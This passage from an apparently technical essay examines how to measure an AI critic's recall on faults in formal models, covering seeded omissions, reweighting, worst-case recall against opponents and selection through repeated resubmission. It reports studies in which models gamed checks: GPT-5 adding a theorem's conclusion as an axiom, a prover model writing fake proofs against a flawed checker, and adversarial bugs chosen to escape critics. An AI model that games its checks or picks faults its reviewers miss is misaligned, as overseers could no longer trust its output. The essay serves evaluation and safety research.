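Seeding can produce omissions if the evaluator starts from a richer model and deletes a component. If the reference model includes the power supply, the evaluator can remove it, its links to the two devices and every comment that mentions it, and then set the devices' overall failure probabilities to 1% and 2%. The result is exactly the faulty model above, and the evaluator knows what is missing.

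Researchers already seed omissions this way. *Fix the Mind, Not the Move* (2026) deletes the harmful side effects of actions from an expert's planning domain to simulate a person who ignores hazards. *Using Language Models for Enhancing the Completeness of Natural-language Requirements* (2023) withholds parts of 40 requirements documents because the researchers had no experts who could identify genuine gaps.

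The reply fails when the reference model never contained the missing component. If no one involved with the tank thought about the power supply, no version of the model includes it and no deletion can reproduce the omission. Seeded omissions are therefore a biased sample, because at least one modeler thought of each missing item and a critic is probably more likely to think of those too. An evaluator can reduce this bias by using old versions of models that engineers extended after an incident. These contain real omissions, although only ones that somebody eventually discovered.

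Even seeded omissions are hard to find. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had AI models and two commercial reviewing tools look for them. An earlier set had been too easy, so Litvak made these harder, partly by deleting text, such as one paper's explanation of how the researchers had calculated their main measure. The best system found 71 of the errors and the worst found 30. Together the systems found 93, and the seven they all missed were omissions. In one of the seven, Litvak had removed a paper's statements about preregistration and about having reported all its measures. Without those statements, a reader can't rule out selective reporting.

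Litvak doesn't report how many of the 100 errors were omissions, so we can't calculate recall separately for omissions and other errors. A language model also judged which findings matched the planted errors, and Litvak checked only some of its decisions. But it's very unlikely that all seven would be omissions if omissions were no harder to find than other errors.

In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested the difference more directly with answer keys, such as a list of all the words in a given set that contain a double letter. Smaller language models detected a wrongly included word six to seven times as often as a missing one. A stronger reviewer flagged 94% of the keys with an extra word and 64% of those with a missing word. However, it also flagged many correct keys, 64% when checking for extra words and 54% when checking for missing ones. An actual error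 raised the rate by 30 percentage points for extra words and 9 for missing ones, and the 9-point increase could be due to chance. Chen and colleagues explain that a reviewer can challenge a word that is on the list, but has to come up with a missing word itself.

A model does much better when it can apply a rule to each candidate. When GPT-5.1 could reason before answering, it wrote nearly complete answer keys, with an average F1 score of 0.98, compared with 0.67 without reasoning. However, there is no rule for listing everything a valve might depend on.

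The audit of Lean statements seems to contradict these results. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 had F1 scores of about 0.5 for detecting omissions and below 0.2 for mistranslations. F1 depends partly on how common each error type is in the test. Another explanation is that the models could read the informal problem, which stated the missing condition, whereas Litvak's reviewers saw only the edited papers. Access to the source isn't always enough, though. In *AbsenceBench* (2025), language models were far worse at locating deleted text than inserted text, even with the original beside the edited version. For the tank, a critic that receives the wiring diagram is much more likely to notice the shared supply.

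### Reweighting recall by type of error

If an evaluator can seed every type of natural error but not in the natural proportions, the correction is simple. Let w_k be the share of natural errors that belong to type k, and r_k the critic's recall on that type. The shares add up to one, and

recall = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … = Σ w_k r_k.

Suppose a critic has the recalls in the table.

| Type | Recall | Share of seeded faults | Share of natural errors |
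|---|---|---|---|
| Local slips | 0.95 | 70% | 30% |
| Wrong conditions | 0.60 | 20% | 30% |
| Missing components | 0.20 | 10% | 40% |

With the seeded mix, the overall recall is

0.70 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.60 + 0.10 × 0.20 = 80.5%,

and with the natural mix it is

0.30 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.20 = 54.5%.

The same critic's expected miss rate on natural errors is more than twice the rate estimated from the seeded test. The evaluator doesn't need to seed the natural mix to find this out. A set with equal numbers of each type would measure recall on missing components more precisely, and applying the weights would then correct the total.

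The formula assumes that within each type, seeded and natural errors are equally easy to find on average. This is doubtful even for slips, since critics in RTLReviewBench missed AI-written bugs more often than they missed mutants. Narrower types make the assumption more plausible but leave fewer errors in each, which makes the recall estimates less certain.

### Where the weights come from

The weights have to come from natural errors that people have collected and classified. *Automated Prototype Generation from Formal Requirements Model* (2018) describes a useful collection, which researchers built by turning four formal models, including one of a cash machine, into working prototypes and using these to look for mistakes. They found 99 errors in the conditions before and after operations, and 173 missing elements, including 60 operations and 28 rules that should always hold. Missing elements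 made up 64% of the total.

Other collections give a very different impression. In *Generating consistent PDDL domains with Large Language Models*, Smirnov, Joublin and colleagues (2024) ran automatic consistency checks on planning models written by GPT-4. Wrong types accounted for 37% of the errors, undeclared parameters for 26%, and missing predicates for only 1.6%. But a predicate counts as "missing" there only if the model uses a condition without declaring it. A model that leaves out the power supply entirely is still consistent, so the checks find no error.

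The weight for omissions could be anywhere from almost zero to 64%, depending on how someone looked for errors. The models and their authors also differed, but the method of discovery probably explains much of the gap. Collections over-represent errors that were easy to find with the method used, and these are often easy for a critic to find too.

Lists of errors found in AI-written planning models can leave out errors that nothing exposed. *Iterative Formalization and Planning in Partially Observable Environments* (2025) classified 27 errors from failed runs, about a third of which were wrong preconditions or effects. It notes that models used in successful runs also contain such errors, which those runs did not expose. *UniDomain* (2025) reports that 39% of its failed planning domains lacked critical actions. Its automatic correction process fixed every error the paper lists, as expected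 if the list includes only errors the process can detect.

A study's set-up can even rule out an omission in advance. In *Large Language Models as Planning Domain Generators*, Oswald, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) gave each language model the complete list of predicates for the domain it had to write. This let them compare the results automatically with a trusted reference, but it also meant that no model could omit a predicate. Weights taken from such a study would be zero for missing variables.

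Litvak suggests correcting this bias by dividing the number of errors found of each type by the detection rate for that type. If critics find 10% of the errors of some type, each one found counts as ten. The table applies this to 200 natural errors in the proportions used above.

| Type | Errors present | Recall | Errors found | Found ÷ recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local slips | 60 | 0.95 | 57 | 60 |
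| Wrong conditions | 60 | 0.60 | 36 | 60 |
| Missing components | 80 | 0.20 | 16 | 80 |

Missing components make up only 15% of the 109 errors found, and weighting each error type's recall by these raw counts would give an overall recall of 72%. Dividing each type's count by its recall recovers the true number of errors of that type, and weighting by those numbers gives the correct figure of 54.5%.

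As Litvak points out, the method breaks down for error types that no system can detect. Suppose the critic finds 20% of seeded missing components but none of the natural ones, perhaps because nobody in the field thinks about them. If it finds 93 errors in total and the method estimates that there are 120, the estimated recall is 78%, while the true recall is 47%.

It is safer to use errors that someone discovered without the critic. For a tank, these could come from incident reports, commissioning tests or audits of similar plants. Examining a model's outputs can also help. *Leveraging Pre-trained Large Language Models to Construct and Utilize World Models* (2023) warns that users may not realize that a planning model lacks a constraint until they see the plans it produces. These methods have biases too. Incident reports, for instance, overrepresent errors with visible consequences. An evaluator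 can calculate recall separately with the weights from each source, and if the results range from 55% to 78%, that range is more informative than their average.

### Bounds for errors that nobody can seed

Some natural errors belong to no seeded type, so the critic's recall on them is unknown. Let u be their share of all natural errors, and let r be the recall on the rest, reweighted if necessary. If the critic finds a fraction x of the errors that can't be seeded, its overall recall is

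(1 − u)r + ux.

Since x lies between 0 and 1, the recall lies between (1 − u)r and (1 − u)r + u. With r = 0.8 and u = 0.25, the range is 60% to 85%. If the critic has found 12 natural errors, Mills's method gives about two remaining errors at 85% recall and eight at 60%.

Seeding more faults makes the estimate of r more precise but doesn't narrow this range, because the range's width is u. Evidence about x can narrow it. The upper end is usually unrealistic, since it assumes that the critic finds every error of a kind that the evaluator couldn't produce. If these errors are at least as hard to find as seeded missing components, for which recall is 0.20, the upper end falls from 85% to 65%. For misconceptions that the critic shares, x is probably close to zero. Anyone who relies on the result for a safety decision should plan for the lower end.

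The evaluator also has to estimate u. One way is to collect natural errors and count those that no available operator could have produced. Just and colleagues found no suitable operator for about 17% of their Java faults. But such counts again include only errors that somebody noticed. The true share may be higher, so calculating the range for several values of u is useful. At u = 0.5, the range is 40% to 90%, and the seeded test provides little information about natural errors.

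### Leaving out one family of operators

An evaluator can test how well a critic's recall on known types of fault predicts its recall on an unfamiliar type by treating each known type as if it were unfamiliar. They sort the mutation operators into families. For each family, they predict the critic's recall from its recall on the other families, then compare the prediction with the actual recall. The table shows an invented example in which each prediction is the average recall on the other four families.

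| Family left out | Predicted recall | Actual recall |
|---|---|---|
| Changed numbers | 69% | 95% |
| Changed comparisons | 70% | 92% |
| Deleted conditions | 71% | 88% |
| Dropped terms | 74% | 75% |
| Deleted components | 88% | 20% |

An evaluator who had never thought of deleting components would have expected the critic to find 88% of the faults made that way. In this example, recall on known families of faults poorly predicts recall on an unfamiliar one, so the evaluator should use the wide range from the bounds. If every prediction had been within five percentage points of the actual recall, the evaluator would have some reason to assume that x is close to r.

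Leaving out a family is even more useful when developers have tuned the critic on seeded faults. Suppose the critic finds 90% of dropped terms if its tuning included that family and 60% if it didn't. The critic has then partly learned to recognize the operator's edits, and 60% is the better guide to errors that resemble none of the tuning examples. *Fix the Mind, Not the Move* similarly trains its system only on cases with one misconception and keeps those with two or three for evaluation.

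This test works only if the families are truly different. Deleting a condition and replacing it with "true" have the same effect, so leaving out one while keeping the other tests almost nothing. Grouping the operators by what a critic needs to know, as in the table of natural errors, is better than grouping them by the kind of edit. But the test can only leave out families that the evaluator has thought of, and all of them start from the same reference model, so if that model lacks the power supply, every family will too.

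## Faults placed or selected to escape the critic

A critic's average recall depends on how common each type of fault is. An opponent who wants a fault to go unnoticed can choose the type that the critic finds least often. An author who keeps submitting drafts until one passes also tends to end up with errors that the critic misses, even without meaning to. Evaluators can search for such faults themselves, but the recall they measure then depends on how hard they search.

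### Average recall and the worst case

The critic in the reweighting example had a recall of 0.95 on local slips, 0.60 on wrong conditions and 0.20 on missing components, which averaged 54.5% on the natural mix. Someone who knows these figures and wants an unsafe valve approved will leave out a component, and the critic will notice only 20% of the time. Reweighting can't fix this, because the opponent puts all the weight on one type. The relevant figure is

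worst-case recall = the smallest r_k among the types k that the opponent can use.

The types of fault an opponent can introduce depend on their access to the model. A supplier who can only fill in failure rates on a fixed form can't remove the power supply from the model. If all the faults this supplier could introduce are local slips, the worst-case recall is 95%. Limiting who may change a model's structure can therefore raise worst-case recall even if the critic doesn't improve. The fault also has to serve the opponent's purpose. A fault that makes the verifier reject a safe valve doesn't help someone selling an unsafe one, so the evaluator should count only faults that change the verdict from unsafe to safe.

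Even 20% may be too high, because it is itself an average. If a test contains equal numbers of missing sensors and missing power supplies, and the critic finds 40% of the missing sensors but none of the missing power supplies, its recall on missing components is 20%. An opponent who knows this will leave out the power supply, for which the critic's recall is zero.

Dividing the faults into narrower types brings the estimate closer to the true worst case, but with few faults in each type, the lowest result may be low by chance. Suppose a critic's true recall is 80% on each of ten types, and the evaluator seeds 20 faults of each. The lowest measured recall among the ten will typically be about 65%. The evaluator can check whether a low result was due to chance by seeding new faults of that type and measuring again.

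An opponent needs to know something about the critic to deliberately choose the type of fault it misses most often. If the critic runs on a public model, the opponent can look for that type by testing the critic as often as they like.

### Selection without intent

To see how much repeated attempts matter, suppose every draft that an agent writes contains a fault, the critic catches each one independently with probability 0.9, and the agent resubmits until a draft passes. The chance that at least one of ten drafts gets through is

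1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 65%.

With a recall of 99%, the chance falls to about 10%, but 105 attempts bring it back to 65%.

In practice some drafts are correct, and the risk that an accepted draft is faulty depends on how many. Suppose the critic catches nine out of ten faulty drafts and never rejects a correct one. If the agent gets 90% of its drafts right, only about 1% of the accepted drafts are faulty. If it gets 1% right, about 91% are.

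Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this pattern in code. They had language models write up to 200 solutions to each short programming task, accepted the first solution that passed a limited set of tests, and then checked it with a much larger set. The share of accepted solutions that were wrong rose with the number of attempts. The models solved the easy tasks within a few attempts, so later attempts went to the hard tasks, where a solution that passed was more likely to be wrong. If a wrong solution did four times as much harm as a correct one did good, it was best to stop after five attempts or fewer for the four models compared.

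The 65% figure holds only if the critic's verdicts on successive drafts are independent, which they rarely are. If every draft repeats the same fault, and the critic either always or never notices that fault, the chance of escape stays at 10% even after ten drafts. The reviewer in Farrag's repeated readings was almost this consistent. Suppose instead that the critic catches half of the possible faults with probability 0.98 and the other half with probability 0.82. Its average recall is still 0.9, but if all ten drafts repeat the same fault, the chance that at least one gets through is 52%.

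Feedback, by contrast, raises the chance that a faulty draft gets through. An agent usually reads the critic's report and changes whatever the critic objected to, which may hide a fault without removing it. If each revision lowers the chance of detection by ten percentage points, a faulty draft has an 85% chance of getting through within five attempts, compared with 41% for independent attempts. The true risk can therefore be well above or below the simple estimate.

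Xu, Quan and Freitas studied a real loop of this kind in *Reasoning without Gold Standards* (2026). One language model translated arguments into a formal language and revised each translation up to five times, until a theorem prover and several judges run by another language model accepted it. On ProofNet, a collection of undergraduate mathematics, 81% of the final translations passed every check, but about one in nine of these was wrong. On e-SNLI, a collection of everyday inferences, about one in five of the translations that passed was wrong. When the researchers removed the judge that compares each formal statement with its source, that share rose to about one in three.

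The ProofNet figure is probably too low because it relies on a language model to identify wrong translations, and in a hand-checked sample that model missed 72% of the unfaithful ones (those that change the source's meaning). The revision loop still improved translations overall, raising the share that were correct in the hand-checked samples from 52% to 60% on ProofNet and from 44% to 52% on e-SNLI.

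Some of the harm was avoidable. Xu and colleagues traced five cases in their two mathematical collections in which a revision made a faithful translation unfaithful. In three, the loop kept the revision because it came closer to passing the prover, and in two of those three a judge had objected. A project that lets the verifier's approval override the critic's objections would select errors in the same way.

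Adding a second critic helps less than it seems because critics often miss the same faults. One of the judges that Xu and colleagues tested missed 92% of the unfaithful translations that another judge had missed. If two critics that each catch 90% of faults overlapped that much, ten attempts would get a fault past both 62% of the time, hardly better than with one critic. If the two were independent, they would together miss only 1% of faults, and ten attempts would succeed about 10% of the time. The judges in Xu's test looked for different problems, so two general-purpose critics may not overlap to the same degree, but Song's and Farrag's results also showed that critics often share misses.

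Training can select for errors on a much larger scale. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026) describes a model trained to write Lean proofs against a checker that let it change the text around the theorem. The model learned to write fake proofs, and 97.6% of its outputs on 1,024 training problems passed the original checks. The developers repaired the checker and resumed training from an earlier version of the model. The resulting model passed the original checks only 68.6% of the time but produced more valid proofs, so comparing the two models by pass rate alone would have favored the worse one.

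A faulty program can also lead a language model to write a faulty specification. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) tested language models that wrote specifications for incorrect programs. The verifier accepted some of these programs, more often because the specification repeated the program's mistake than because it was merely too weak. One of Specula's agents made a similar error when it changed its model of Kudu to reproduce a recorded run.

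### Do language models game formalization?

Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026), in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, tested whether language models mistranslate a problem when that makes it easier to prove. They count an unfaithful translation as gaming if it allows a proof that a faithful translation would not. This definition does not depend on intent, which suits the measurement of critics, since a mistranslation can get an unsafe valve approved whether or not it was deliberate.

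GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, both models from 2025, were each given 303 logic problems in English and had to determine whether each problem's conclusion followed from its premises. They wrote the premises as axioms in Lean and tried to prove the conclusion or its negation. Lean checked the proofs but could not check whether the axioms matched the English. A model that writes a formal world model from a description can likewise depart from that description without the proof checker detecting it.

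In one set-up, each model wrote the axioms and the proof together. The researchers let it choose its answer in one condition and told it which answer to prove in another. In a third, they also hinted that a literal translation might not be enough. Both models usually reported failure when they couldn't find a proof. Across the three conditions they produced 124 valid proofs of wrong answers, and a judge, Claude Opus 4.5, found an unfaithful translation in only 29 of them. The hint seems to have made unfaithful translations more common, since they appeared in 35% of the wrong answers given after it and 16% of the others.

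In another set-up, the model first wrote the axioms and then, in a separate step, was given them and told to prove the conclusion without changing them. GPT-5 added axioms anyway in 107 of 909 runs. The judge examined 105 of these cases and found that in 59, GPT-5 had added the conclusion itself as an axiom. GPT-5 did this mostly after other attempts at a proof had failed. A program could easily detect these changes by comparing the axioms before and after.

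DeepSeek-R1 almost never changed the axioms in the second step, but some of its translations were already wrong. One problem has the premise that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo and the conclusion that it won the most at the last summer Olympics. DeepSeek-R1 translated the premise as a statement about the last Olympics, which made it identical to the conclusion and the proof trivial. The conclusion happened to be true, so the model's answer was correct, and comparing axioms between steps did not reveal the error. The judge missed it too. In another problem, the judge missed that DeepSeek-R1 had turned "a design by Max" into a design that Max adores.

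Kim and colleagues checked 50 of the judge's decisions by hand and found six in which it had missed an error. They don't report how many of the 50 translations were unfaithful, so we can't calculate the judge's recall. The 50 cases also came from groups that were already somewhat suspect, such as wrong answers and altered axioms. Errors like the one about the medals, which raised no suspicion, could be harder for the judge to find.

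The study is fairly reassuring about how often these models forced a proof when they wrote everything in one step, but less so about critics, because its counts omit the unfaithful translations that nobody detected.

Kim and colleagues asked models to prove each conclusion true and also to prove it false, a method that could be useful for world models. If a model succeeded at both, at least one translation was wrong or the problem itself was defective. On one of the two collections, most of these conflicts came from defective problems, such as those with contradictory premises. For the tank, an evaluator could ask one agent to show that valve A meets the limit and another to show that it doesn't, using the same documents. If both succeed, comparing their formal models will show which assumption decides the verdict. An error that both agents make would stay hidden.

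### CriticGPT and its adversarial bugs

The main precedent for adversarial seeding is the 2024 work on CriticGPT. Its models are long out of date, but the method is still instructive. Contractors checked that an AI critic missed each seeded bug at least once in three attempts, and they described each bug as if they had found it in a review. OpenAI twice replaced the critic used for these checks, so some of the bugs were adversarial to ordinary ChatGPT and others to an early CriticGPT.

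McAleese and colleagues wanted these bugs mainly for training. When reviewers compared critiques of unaltered code, they often disagreed about which was better. They agreed more often when the code contained a known bug, which gave them something definite to look for. Critics trained without inserted bugs did much worse, both on inserted bugs and on bugs that people had found in ChatGPT's answers. McAleese and colleagues suspect that the reviewers' disagreements had made the training signal too noisy.

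However, CriticGPT was trained on inserted bugs, and its improvement over ChatGPT was larger on inserted bugs than on naturally occurring ones. It also learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the inserted bugs. Some of the improvement carried over to natural bugs, where reviewers preferred CriticGPT's critiques to ChatGPT's in 63% of comparisons. But an evaluator who measured recall only on inserted bugs would have overestimated the improvement on natural ones.

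The team also trained classifiers to tell altered code from unaltered code, to check that the editing had left no obvious marks. Small models could hardly tell the difference. Larger ones did better, though perhaps by detecting the bugs rather than marks of editing. The critics didn't seem to depend on the same clues as the classifiers. In the 10% of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, critics still found the inserted bug about 54% of the time.

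### What an adversarial test measures

One way to account for opponents is to seed adversarial faults and treat the critic's recall on them as a cautious estimate. This works as a stress test. If a critic does badly against a simple search for faults it misses, it will probably do at least as badly against a better search, and the missed faults show where it needs to improve. A good result is harder to interpret because it depends on the rule for choosing the faults.

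The table applies two rules to the critic with recalls of 0.95, 0.60 and 0.20, starting from the seeded mix. The calculation assumes that the critic's readings of a fault are independent and that the critic is equally likely to find each fault of a given type.

| Faults kept | Local slips | Wrong conditions | Missing components | Recall on a new reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 70% | 20% | 10% | 80.5% |
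| Missed at least once in three readings | 28% | 44% | 28% | 59% |
| Missed in all three readings | 0.1% | 20% | 80% | 28% |

The middle row corresponds to the rule OpenAI gave its contractors. That rule lowers the measured recall considerably, but it is still almost three times the worst-case recall of 20%. The last column has to come from new readings because every fault in the bottom row escaped all three readings used to select it, so scoring the critic on those readings would give a recall of zero.

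A larger search can find a fault that escapes the critic even when a smaller one finds none. Suppose a search tries 300 faults and the critic catches them all. With 95% confidence, the chance that a fault from this search escapes is at most about 1%. But if the chance is 1%, a search of 1,000 faults would almost certainly find one that escapes. A smarter search might need only a few attempts, and the test doesn't measure how likely that is.

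The amount of computation given to the critic also matters. McAleese and colleagues sampled many ChatGPT solutions to hard competition problems and paired solutions that passed the tests with ones that failed. Contractors then tried to pick the correct solution from each pair, and the AI critiques did not help them significantly. The team suspected this was because finding the solutions had taken far more computation than writing the critiques. An evaluator should therefore report how much computation went into both the search and the review.

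McAleese and colleagues suggested training models to insert bugs instead of paying people to do it, and later researchers have trained such models to improve systems that fix bugs. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025), a single model both inserts bugs and tries to fix them. As the inserter, it earns a higher reward the less often its own attempted fixes succeed, but it loses that reward if they all fail. *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair* (Choi, Kaya and colleagues, 2026) also penalizes bugs that are never fixed. This makes sense in training, because the fixer learns nothing from those bugs. But when measuring a critic's worst case, the faults it never finds matter most, so an evaluator who used one of these models would have to change its reward.

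Adversarial faults can also become less realistic as the search continues. Choi and colleagues trained one model both to create bugs and to fix them. The bugs became harder, and the model got better at fixing the kind it created. Its performance on bugs that people had written or edited improved at first and then declined. Adding real examples to the training, and rewarding bugs that resembled them, raised the average share of bugs fixed from 29% to 36%, and as few as 50 examples helped. The models in this experiment were told that each program had a bug and which tests failed, so the results may not carry over exactly to critics. Still, recall on adversarial faults is a poor estimate of recall on natural errors, and an evaluator should report the two separately.

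A critic trained on a fixed set of adversarial faults learns to find those faults, so its recall on them is a poor guide to its recall on new ones. *Peer Pressure* (Pahwa, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share of hidden security flaws that escaped a fixed reviewer rose from 19% to 37% as the attacking model trained. A reviewer trained against a fixed attacker reached 60.8% accuracy on unfamiliar programs, compared with 64.8% for one whose attacker kept adapting. Each time the critic is retrained, an evaluator therefore needs to search for new faults that escape it.
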